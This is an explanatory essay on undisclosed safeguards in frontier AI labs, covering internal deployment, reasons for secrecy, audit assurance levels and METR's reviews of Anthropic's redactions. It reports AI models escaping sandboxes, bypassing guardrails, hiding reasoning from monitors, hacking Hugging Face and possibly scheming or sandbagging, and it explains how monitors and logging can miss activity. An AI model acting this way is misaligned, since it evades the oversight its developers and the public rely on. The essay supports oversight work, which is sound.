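# Undisclosed safeguards in high-risk AI projects and how audits can verify them

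## What developers keep private about their safeguards, and why

Companies that build the most capable AI systems make public only part of how they safeguard them. For example, a company may announce that it monitors what an AI system does on its computers, but not say what the monitoring is meant to detect or how often it fails. Some of this secrecy is sensible because the missing details would help an attacker, but secrecy can also hide a safeguard that barely works. The public can't easily tell these cases apart, which explains the interest in third-party audits, in which outside reviewers use non-public information to check a company's safety claims and practices against a standard.

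A high-risk AI project develops or uses an AI system that could do severe harm if somebody stole or misused it, or if it acted against its developer's intentions. Such a project usually centres on a frontier model, one of the most capable models at the time. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

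### Internal deployment

The main example is internal deployment, the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer usually gives a new model first to its own staff, who test it and work with it for weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, internally from 24 February 2026. When it announced the model on 7 April, it gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

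In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model with the working name Model 2, which it had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its researchers were using the model to write software and automate engineering work (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). On an internal test of 449 real research and development problems, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's released flagship, according to an article by Lü Qian (吕倩) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a full substitute for its technical staff would need to score at least 85%.

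The subject is pressing now because many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that anyone can safely release their companies' strongest internal models. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can pause releases and still use its models internally, and an Anthropic spokesperson had told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

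In their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a model can be more dangerous inside the company than on the market. It often has access to systems that customers' copies cannot reach, such as the computers that train new models, the tests used to judge their safety, and model weights. It tends to be more capable than anything on sale, and outsiders have had little chance to test it. Staff also sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the protections that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. The model itself could cause harm, for example by deliberately underperforming on a safety test or planting a flaw in code. An employee or contractor could also misuse the model, steal it or tamper with it.

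Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the public has a stake in this even if every released product is safe, because companies use their internal models to build the next public ones. If an internal model corrupts its successor's training data, customers will receive a model trained on that data.

Writers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) defined it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "exclusively". Their test is whether a model performs privileged tasks, meaning those that shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such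 as generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core systems.

Suppose a company sells a model to the public and also lets it rewrite the code that trains the next model. That second use bears most on safety, but it counts as internal deployment only under the task-based definition, so the company would have none to report under the exclusive one. The broader, task-based definition is more useful for judging safeguards, since a monitor serves the same purpose whether or not customers can also use the model. Charnock and colleagues keep a separate term, "unreleased models", for the special problem of models whose abilities nobody outside the developer has measured.

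### Safeguards and alignment practices

A safeguard is a measure that blocks, detects or limits harm from a model or its misuse. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose under current safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action outright.

Offline monitoring software checks records of what a model has already done and flags anything suspicious. It can catch a pattern of bad behaviour, but only after the first bad act. Blocking measures work earlier. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps a model away from the internet and company systems. A blocking classifier is a program that identifies unacceptable text or actions and stops them. Human code review is slower, since an engineer reads each change a model proposes and approves or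 rejects it. Stix and colleagues expected this review to become hard to sustain once models write code faster than people can read it.

Access limits determine who can use a model and what the model can reach. A company might open a model to all staff, to chosen teams or to a few leaders. Stix and colleagues point out that narrower access leaves fewer people able to misuse the model, but also reduces oversight of those who can use it. Weight security protects the model's weights from theft. Rules for staff cover permitted uses, incident reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns. A company can also set conditions that must be met before its own staff can use a model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic stress-tested Mythos Preview during a 24-hour window before wide internal use.

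Stix and colleagues suspected in 2025 that these internal safeguards would be weaker than the public ones. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff who want its full capability have a reason to loosen them, and a company's reputation is less at risk when customers aren't watching. Stix and colleagues called this view speculative because they had almost no public evidence.

Safeguards differ from alignment practices, which are training meant to shape how a model behaves. Charnock and colleagues rely heavily on this distinction. An attacker will learn little about where a filter fails from the written principles a developer trains its model to follow, but could learn it from a description of the filter or the monitoring setup. So developers can usually be open about alignment practices with little risk to security, but they need to be more careful with details of safeguards.

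Scores from tests of how often a model deceives or misbehaves are a third kind of information, which fits neither side well. They are of little use to an attacker but can badly embarrass the developer, so when a company withholds them, security is probably not the main reason.

Public disclosure means releasing information to everyone. Sharing the same information with an auditor or a regulator carries different risks, and several of the reasons for secrecy apply only to public disclosure.

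### The reasons for secrecy

Developers state some of their reasons openly. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacted text from the public version if the text would increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Researchers have added other reasons, some less flattering to developers.

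One reason developers keep details of their safeguards private is that attackers could use them. Someone who knows what a classifier flags can rephrase a request until the classifier lets it through. An employee who intends to steal from the company may gain even more, since he already has access to its systems and mainly needs to know what it monitors. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their protections against insiders only in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description could help someone get around them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report already takes a similar approach. It gives the public an overview of the security of its model weights, but the appendix just before that overview is completely removed, including its title, so readers can't tell what it covers.

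The adversary may also be a misaligned model, one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a model could use information about safeguards to evade them. Language models learn from published text, so a detailed public account of a monitor may end up in the training data of the next model it monitors. Some of this evasion may already have begun. Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or produced cover stories for human monitors.

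Keeping safeguards secret from the public solves only part of that problem, however. Stix and colleagues imagined a model that could read its company's oversight mechanisms because it reviewed the company's code. By August 2026 Anthropic had given an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code so that it could check a draft of the risk report for omissions and excessive redactions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer that wants to keep a monitor's workings from its models has to restrict what the models can read inside the company, because redacting a public report doesn't change their internal access.

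Some test results are dangerous to publish, whichever developer's safeguards they concern. To find out how much protection a model needs, a developer has to test what the model can do without any. Delaney and colleagues describe an Anthropic trial in which one group worked on a virology protocol with a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, while other groups had an older model or no AI help. A complete write-up would show which steps the model had helped with, which could be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Mythos Preview can also find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own, and a public list of those flaws would help attackers until the software's makers fixed them. The list would be much less dangerous after that, but the virology details would not become safer in the same way.

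Developers also withhold details to protect trade secrets, which are legally protected information that has commercial value because it is secret. A full description of internal use could reveal to competitors where in the training process a company relies on its models, how it divides its computing power, or that it has started a large training run long before any release. Charnock and colleagues think that delaying disclosure and publishing coarser figures would address most of these concerns. A developer could tell regulators at once which family a model belongs to and tell the public a little later, or publish a normalised figure instead of raw computing hours. Anthropic's published estimate that Mythos Preview gave its staff a fourfold average productivity gain shows that companies will sometimes release revealing summary figures.

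The same information could also speed up a race. If one company revealed that it had moved a large part of its computing power to automated AI research, others might feel they had to follow, and Charnock and colleagues count this as a real drawback of publication. Stix and colleagues describe a more self-interested motive, in which a company keeps its models and knowledge from rivals because it expects the winner to take the whole market. A company with either motive behaves the same way. When Anthropic kept Model 2 in-house, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, listed three plausible good reasons, which were that Anthropic worried about accelerating others, that the model was dangerous, or that it was specialised for internal tasks, but he had no way to tell which applied.

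Legal and reputational exposure is another common reason for keeping safeguards private. A company that reveals that its models work for long stretches without a human checking them invites attention from regulators and the press. What it publishes also becomes a record that regulators can use if the claims turn out to be incomplete or misleading. Incidents increase this exposure. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, an Axios story from September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken problematic steps, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping sandboxes. Many of these cases had not become public. This is partly for innocent reasons, since the investigations were still running, some of the testing was meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most incidents had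 caused no known harm in the world. But a company that fears a lawsuit also has a reason to let an investigation run on, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies.

Finally, silence can hide a safeguard that does not work. According to Lü's account of Anthropic's August risk report, a setting meant for internal use switched off the company's classifiers against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, across some 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off logging, so ordinary monitoring missed the gap for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse, though without the usual logs the reviewers presumably had less data to examine.

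Anthropic published the account itself and apparently had not known about the gap while it lasted. During that year, Anthropic and anyone else who assumed that the biological filters covered everybody were wrong about 50,000 people. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic was honest about what it knew would have missed the problem. The case gives some support to Stix and colleagues' suspicion that protection may be weaker out of public view, but one accident at one company is little evidence of how common such lapses are.

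### A public summary and a private version

Concerns about attackers, dangerous knowledge and trade secrets are much stronger reasons against publishing details of safeguards than against sharing them with a few people whom the company can trust to keep them safe. Charnock and colleagues base their proposal on this difference.

A developer could disclose information about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Under capabilities, it would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones and how they score on tests of AI research skill. Usage covers the tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Safety mitigations cover alignment practices, safeguards and stress tests, including whether the developer has tried to train a model to fool its monitors. Governance covers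 prohibited uses, the number and seniority of people with access, and the planned response to worrying behaviour.

For a developer unwilling to answer everything, they pick out four questions that would cost little and tell outsiders much:

- What concerning behaviour does the company monitor for, and what will it do when it sees some?
- How far do the internal models' capabilities diverge from those of the public models?
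- Which safety mitigations are in place?
- How much of the change to the training process does an expert review, and by what method?

They see little downside to answering the last question as it stands. They suggest that a future version could also track the defects reviewers find, but that those figures may belong in private summaries to regulators because publishing them could reveal gaps in oversight.

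Developers would then release the information in two versions. The public would get a high-level report, redacted where even a summary would reveal too much. Regulators and independent evaluators would get the details through the kind of secure channels that auditors in other industries already use. Developers would issue a new report with every significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. California and New York already require confidential summaries of internal risk, which gives part of the private version a legal basis. But under the proposal, developers would decide what goes into each version until somebody has worked out how risky each kind of disclosure is.

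Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot remove the fear of an unfavourable finding. A private report spares a company bad publicity, but a regulator can still read it and judge the safeguards inadequate, and the report would be pointless otherwise. They reply that developers benefit from finding weaknesses early, before an accident or enforcement case exposes them. This is convincing for a flaw that is easy to fix, but less so when the remedy would be to take a model away from the engineers who depend on it, which is also when a company has the most to gain from keeping quiet.

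METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raises a further worry about forced publication. A company that must publish whatever it finds can keep its record clean by fixing problems or by not looking for them. The September incident counts illustrate this incentive. Mills's sources explained that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour adds up to tens of thousands of incidents. A company that ran a tenth of the tests would report roughly a tenth of the incidents without being any safer.

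Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs, in a test where it could not solve the task any other way. A developer cannot lower such a rate just by testing less, but it can lower it by using tests that are less likely to provoke the behavior, and a reader who sees only the percentage will not know.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers keep their reviews confidential, which may make companies more willing to share information but would keep the findings from the public. They accept that either kind of report is hard to verify, because a developer could understate its risks and nobody without access would notice. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published statements leave a record. That argument applies better to false statements than to omissions, which leave no statement to disprove later.

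### What an outsider can infer from silence

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy appears to require the company, within 30 days of some internal deployments, to publish a discussion of how the new model affects its earlier risk analysis. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for 42 days when it announced the model. A 2026 forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argued that the company had broken its rule. But the rule covers only some internal deployments, and whether this was one of them depends on facts that the company knew better than its critics. Outsiders could not tell from the silence whether Anthropic had missed a duty or had judged that it had none. Mowshowitz had the same difficulty with the August report. He was moderately reassured, on the presumption that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst.

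Some invented numbers show how much silence can tell an outsider. Suppose there are 10 developers, of which 7 have sound safeguards and 3 have weak ones. All the weak developers stay silent about the details. So do 60% of the sound ones, for reasons like those above, which makes 4.2 developers on average. The silent group then numbers 7.2, and the probability that a silent developer is weak is

3 / (3 + 4.2) = 3 / 7.2 ≈ 42%.

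Before accounting for silence, the probability that a developer's safeguards were weak was 30%. Silence raises that probability only slightly, so a silent developer is still more likely to have sound safeguards than weak ones.

Now suppose that an auditor examines every silent developer, and that the audit passes 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the weak ones. On average 3.99 sound developers pass and 0.6 weak ones do. The probability that a developer is weak, given that it stayed silent and passed, is

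0.6 / (0.6 + 3.99) ≈ 13%.

After a failure it is 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.21), or about 92%. In either case, the outsider has not seen any of the safeguards. He needs the verdict and a rough idea of how often the audit is wrong, which is much harder to find.

The results depend on the assumptions to very different degrees. The table changes one invented number at a time.

| Change | Weak, given silence | Weak, given silence and a pass |
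|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 13% |
| All sound developers stay silent | 30% | 8% |
| Only 10% of sound developers stay silent | 81% | 47% |
| 5 of the 10 developers are weak | 63% | 26% |
| The audit passes 60% of weak developers | 42% | 31% |

How much a developer's silence reveals depends heavily on how many developers with good safeguards publish details about them. If none do, silence carries no information and the figure stays at the original 30%. If nearly all do, silence strongly suggests weak safeguards. Developers with good safeguards could therefore make those with weak ones easier to spot by publishing more, though each would face the drawbacks of its own disclosure.

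The value of a pass depends mostly on how many weak developers the audit catches. If it lets 60% of them through, a pass lowers the probability that a developer is weak only from 42% to 31%, about what it was before considering the developer's silence. Failing more sound developers hardly changes what a pass means. If the audit passed 80% of them instead of 95%, the 13% would rise to 15%.

Two other assumptions are easy to overlook. The first is that weak developers never publish, so any developer that publishes must be sound. If one of the three weak developers published a flattering account of its safeguards, the probability that a silent developer is weak would fall to 2/6.2, or 32%, but about a quarter of the developers that published (1 in 3.8) would now be weak. The second is that the auditor sees every silent developer. If companies can decline an audit, the weak ones have the most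 reason to do so, and the passes will come mainly from companies that had little to fear from one.

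## A proposed scale of audits for frontier AI companies

The public can't tell from a pass-or-fail verdict alone how many developers with weak safeguards the audit would have caught. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits on a four-step scale, so that readers can distinguish a quick check from a deep investigation.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, released the paper in January 2026 as he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The nonprofit is built on the idea that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) put it. AVERI is mainly a think tank. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that it wasn't exactly trying to be the auditor, though it planned some pilot audits.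 In August it took part in one that tested a Google model on questions Google couldn't see. Google DeepMind (2026) described the method.

The paper has 48 authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that already assess AI companies and could gain work if audits became normal.

### What an audit would check

Brundage and colleagues divide a frontier AI audit into verification and evaluation, both based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means checking whether a particular claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, is true. Evaluation means measuring or judging a company's systems and practices against a standard, whatever the company says about them.

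Suppose a company claims that its staff review 10% of what its internal models do. An auditor might verify the claim and still judge that 10% is far too little. But that judgment needs a standard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written a detailed, widely accepted one. Existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its quality. Until that changes, auditors will often have to measure a company against its own promises, which favours companies that promise little.

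The paper argues that publishing more information cannot close the gap in trust, because some details should stay confidential and most readers could not interpret the rest without expert help. A report that a monitor caught 90% of simulated attacks means little to someone who can't judge how hard the attacks were to detect. Some developers accept part of this argument. Anthropic (2026), for example, wrote in its June policy framework that transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI.

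An auditor can read the confidential material, interpret it and publish a conclusion. The public then has to trust the auditor, so it needs to know how much the auditor saw and what the auditor accepted without checking.

### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. It isn't a safety rating, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Each level includes the access auditors get at the levels below it.

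**AAL-1 (limited assurance)** covers one AI system. The auditor has black-box access, which means sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs without seeing its internal workings. The auditor can test several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch off some safety classifiers. The company also supplies an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about training, and the auditor interviews a few key staff.

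An audit like this can find basic safeguard failures and dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so the audit can't detect intentional concealment, systems the company hasn't mentioned, or differences between what the documents describe and what staff do.

**AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** covers one or more systems and some of the company's wider practices. The auditor gets grey-box access (a partial view of a model's internals), samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, unredacted safety documents and information on past incidents. Interviews extend to safety, security, policy and product staff. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use.

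At this level, the conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence. The audit can expose negligence, cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and practice, but only in the areas the auditor samples. The auditor assumes that other areas are similar and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The audit could therefore miss a hidden training run or a long-running cover-up.

**AAL-3 (high assurance)** covers the whole company. The auditor has white-box access to every model, meaning a full view of its internals, and can examine any process or decision. Automated tools continuously monitor computing use and changes to models, and the auditor can read internal communications about safety. This should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the computing records are good enough. It could still fail if someone compromised the monitoring tools or if several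 parties colluded.

**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** is meant to work even against a rich and determined company that tries to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, examine hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The authors borrow from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an AI safety agreement. Even AAL-4 could miss a completely new method of evasion.

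The paper gives rough costs, which the authors call very uncertain, and guesses about when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already, in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
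| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so companies could start immediately. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that have built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. These companies are likely to create the greatest risks first, and AAL-2 would let an auditor rely less on what they say. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend the top two levels because the methods aren't ready.

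Both recommended levels assume that the developer is basically honest. An AAL-2 audit has a good chance of finding safeguards that are weak through carelessness, but a developer that deliberately hides weak safeguards might well pass. Still, honest mistakes may be a large part of the problem. As far as anyone knows, the gap in Anthropic's biological filters for contractors was an honest mistake.

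### Publication and bad findings

The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full audit report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The summary should at least give the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. If the company and auditor disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator or a future standards body would settle it. This would limit the company's control over what is published, but it depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

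The company could correct factual errors in a draft and fix problems before the results came out. This gives it a good reason to cooperate, and repairing a safeguard is more useful than publishing an embarrassing report about it. But a reader might see a favorable conclusion and never learn that the safeguard had failed for a year. A fair summary would presumably need to mention such a failure if it was material, meaning important enough to change a reader's view of the risk.

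An audit alone would not force a company to do anything. The hope is that customers, insurers and government buyers will prefer audited companies, and the paper discusses legal requirements as a further step. It also calls for an oversight body that could remove an auditor's accreditation for bad work, and a way of paying auditors that doesn't leave them dependent on the companies they audit.

### Access for outside testers

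Also in January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposed a narrower scale for outsiders who test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Its three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, describe what the company gives these testers, whereas the AALs describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

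| Level | Access to the model | Some of the information provided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without training to refuse harmful requests | System prompt, topics in the training data, claims about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training on the tester's own data | Detailed methods of internal tests, more settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
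| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to fit the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They consider AL1 the minimum under the code, AL2 the state of the art, and AL3 a step beyond it. They think frontier companies can clearly provide AL2, although testers have often had much less access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking is provisional because Charnock and colleagues had to rely on public information about what companies already provide.

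Under the scale, testers learn at AL1 how a model's filters and monitors are built and how well they perform, but they get the rules on which employees may use a model only at AL3. A tester at AL1 or AL2 could therefore know a lot about a product's safeguards and very little about those on internal deployment.

Auditors who can examine only the finished model may also miss what happened during training. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that a model might start scheming partway through training and then learn to hide it, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. Examining those responses would mean auditing how the company's staff behaved, as well as testing the model.

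*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a more limited role for outsiders. It says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Assessors might confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, look for weaknesses with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity. The report leaves the timing and depth of assessments largely to developers and recommends giving assessors only "the minimum information necessary". It states that it doesn't cover broader AI auditing.

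Brundage and colleagues agree with the industry report that audits can't replace internal safety work, but they disagree with it about how much outsiders should see and who should set the questions. Minimum access is sensible for a narrow question, since someone testing a filter for dangerous virology doesn't need the company's training code. It works badly for finding out whether the company has left something out, because nobody can tell in advance which information would reveal the omission.

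At least one member of the forum has since gone further. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on developers to have at least one qualified independent evaluator review their tests and risk reports and publish the review. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, though the company could redact some material.

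### The completeness problem

An auditor cannot check a project it does not know about. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. It is hard to solve because small actions can have large consequences. An engineer can disable a safety feature with a minor change, and a thief could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

One remedy is to audit the whole company. The paper warns against "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-protected flagship product and misses a riskier internal model. A company may also guard its public service but leave its training systems exposed, or change a setting after the audit so the results no longer apply. A company-wide audit makes these problems less likely, but it costs more, and the auditor still starts from the company's description of itself.

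An auditor and a company can also agree on a scope that excludes an important question. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises for a review that METR published. They reconstructed much of what the agents had done, but the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose during training, as MINT Research reported. The review disclosed its scope, so the public at least knows about this gap.

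A company could also keep a project register that lists every model, training run and important internal use, and names a person responsible for each. This would give an auditor something definite to check and might help the company find projects its leaders had forgotten. But the company writes the register, so a secret project won't be on it. Someone also has to decide what counts as a separate project, and a new use of an existing model is easy to leave off.

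Auditors can use computing records to check the register. Training a large model takes many chips for a long time, so an auditor can add up the computing power used by the registered projects and compare it with the total the company owns or rents. A large difference suggests that the register is incomplete.

However, a small gap in these records can hide a lot of computing. If a company had 500,000 chips and could account for 99% of their use, the remaining 1% would equal 5,000 chips running all year. Many dangerous changes, including the disabled safety feature, need hardly any computing power. Accurate records are also hard to produce, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing largely on trust.

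Staff interviews can uncover things that no record shows. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quoted Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's experience, auditors mainly need access to people, and a million documents are as useless to them as none. But only a few employees may know about a secret project, and they may fear losing their jobs if they mention it. Auditors who work alongside staff every day may hear more, but Chiodo warned that they also make friends and become reluctant to criticise. The paper suggests protected channels for whistleblowers, and even cash rewards, which could reduce the fear but would not reveal a problem that no employee has noticed.

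Executives could also sign a statement that they have disclosed every relevant project, which would make a deliberate lie riskier for them. A signature adds little when the executive is honestly mistaken, as Anthropic's leaders would presumably have been if they had signed a statement that the biological filters covered everyone. Even a true statement can be weak evidence. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict its own internal results, but an assurance like that doesn't let an evaluator check those results.

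These remedies are more useful together, since a company would find it much harder to hide a large training run from the register, the computing records and the staff all at once. Small changes and honest oversights are still the most likely to be missed. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. This discourages companies from refusing access, but only to things the auditor knows to ask for.

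### Checking one claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that "all internal agent activity is logged". An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, for example by writing and running code. The auditor first has to establish what the claim means, such as whether "internal" includes contractors and whether "activity" means every command an agent runs or only its final output. The paper doesn't discuss this example, but its descriptions of the four levels suggest what an auditor would do.

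At AAL-1, the auditor would ask for the logging policy, a description of the logging system and a written statement that the system covers all agents. The auditor could also run test tasks on the audited system and ask for the logs. If the logs were there, the auditor could say that logging worked in those tests. For every other system, the auditor would have to rely on the company's statement.

At AAL-2, the auditor would ask for samples of real logs, the settings that control logging, and reports of past failures. Engineers who run agents could say whether they ever turn logging off. To find missing sessions, the auditor needs to pick sessions at random from a separate record, such as computing bills, and look for each one in the log. A sample taken from the log itself would contain only logged sessions, so it would reveal no missing ones, however large it was.

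If a fraction *p* of sessions is missing from the log, the probability that a random sample of *n* sessions includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 1% of sessions missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of exposing the gap. With 0.1% missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 sessions to get back to 95%. Even then, the separate record has to cover the whole company, because a bigger sample won't reveal one team's agents if they run on rented computers that appear in neither record.

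At AAL-3, the auditor would ask the company to compare its logs with computing use across the company, continuously and automatically, with an alert whenever somebody switches logging off. This would probably have exposed the missing logs of Anthropic's contractors, if it had covered their chats as well as agents' work. At AAL-1, the company would probably have assured the auditor, sincerely but wrongly, that everything was fine. An AAL-2 auditor would have found the problem only if the sample included the contractors.

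At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that the company might fake its logs. The auditor would therefore want logs that even the company's administrators couldn't secretly change, and hardware checks to confirm that the records included every computer. Separate teams would try to run an agent without leaving a trace, and inspectors would arrive unannounced.

The claim could pass all these checks even if nobody read the logs, so the auditor should also evaluate how the company uses them. Reading them can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had about 1,300 agent transcripts and spent roughly $400,000 on AI tools to analyse their evidence. That is about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost, and the investigators still weren't sure they could trust the AI's findings.

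## METR's check of the redactions in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR read passages of its risk reports that it kept from the public. METR judged whether Anthropic's argument about risk was sound. In its reviews of October 2025 and March 2026, METR also judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions.

Both reviews dealt with sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts harmfully on its own and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might corrupt the training data of its successors or set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. To argue that sabotage is unlikely, a developer has to discuss its internal safeguards and training methods, which are the subjects it least wants to describe in public.

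### What Anthropic shared

The arrangement began as a trial with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the sabotage risk from models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. The report was practice for requirements that the company's safety policy might later impose, and it concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

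According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team had access from 20 August to both the unredacted draft and the version with Anthropic's proposed redactions. The team also received a critical review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier safety tests, and the internal evidence behind a conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a capability threshold.

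METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and another was that Anthropic had not held back anything else a researcher would consider essential. METR published the checklist questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. It first replied that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intent, and it is weaker evidence if training has discouraged the model from writing such signs down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who hadn't asked for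 details would have relied on it in good faith.

Anthropic gave METR a draft of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published that March, lists the unredacted text, a draft of the stress-testing team's review, and answers to more than two dozen questions among the material METR received. The two organizations talked in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. METR sent its first review on 25 February, Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that version too.

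### The four tests for a redaction

In both reviews, METR assessed the redactions on scope, justification, balance and materiality. The table gives its findings for the Opus 4.6 report.

| Test | Question | Finding for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Is the public reason for the removal a good one? | Broadly yes, with reservations about two labels |
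| Balance | Is the removal a reasonable compromise between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? | Yes for all five, but Anthropic could publish part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Does the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

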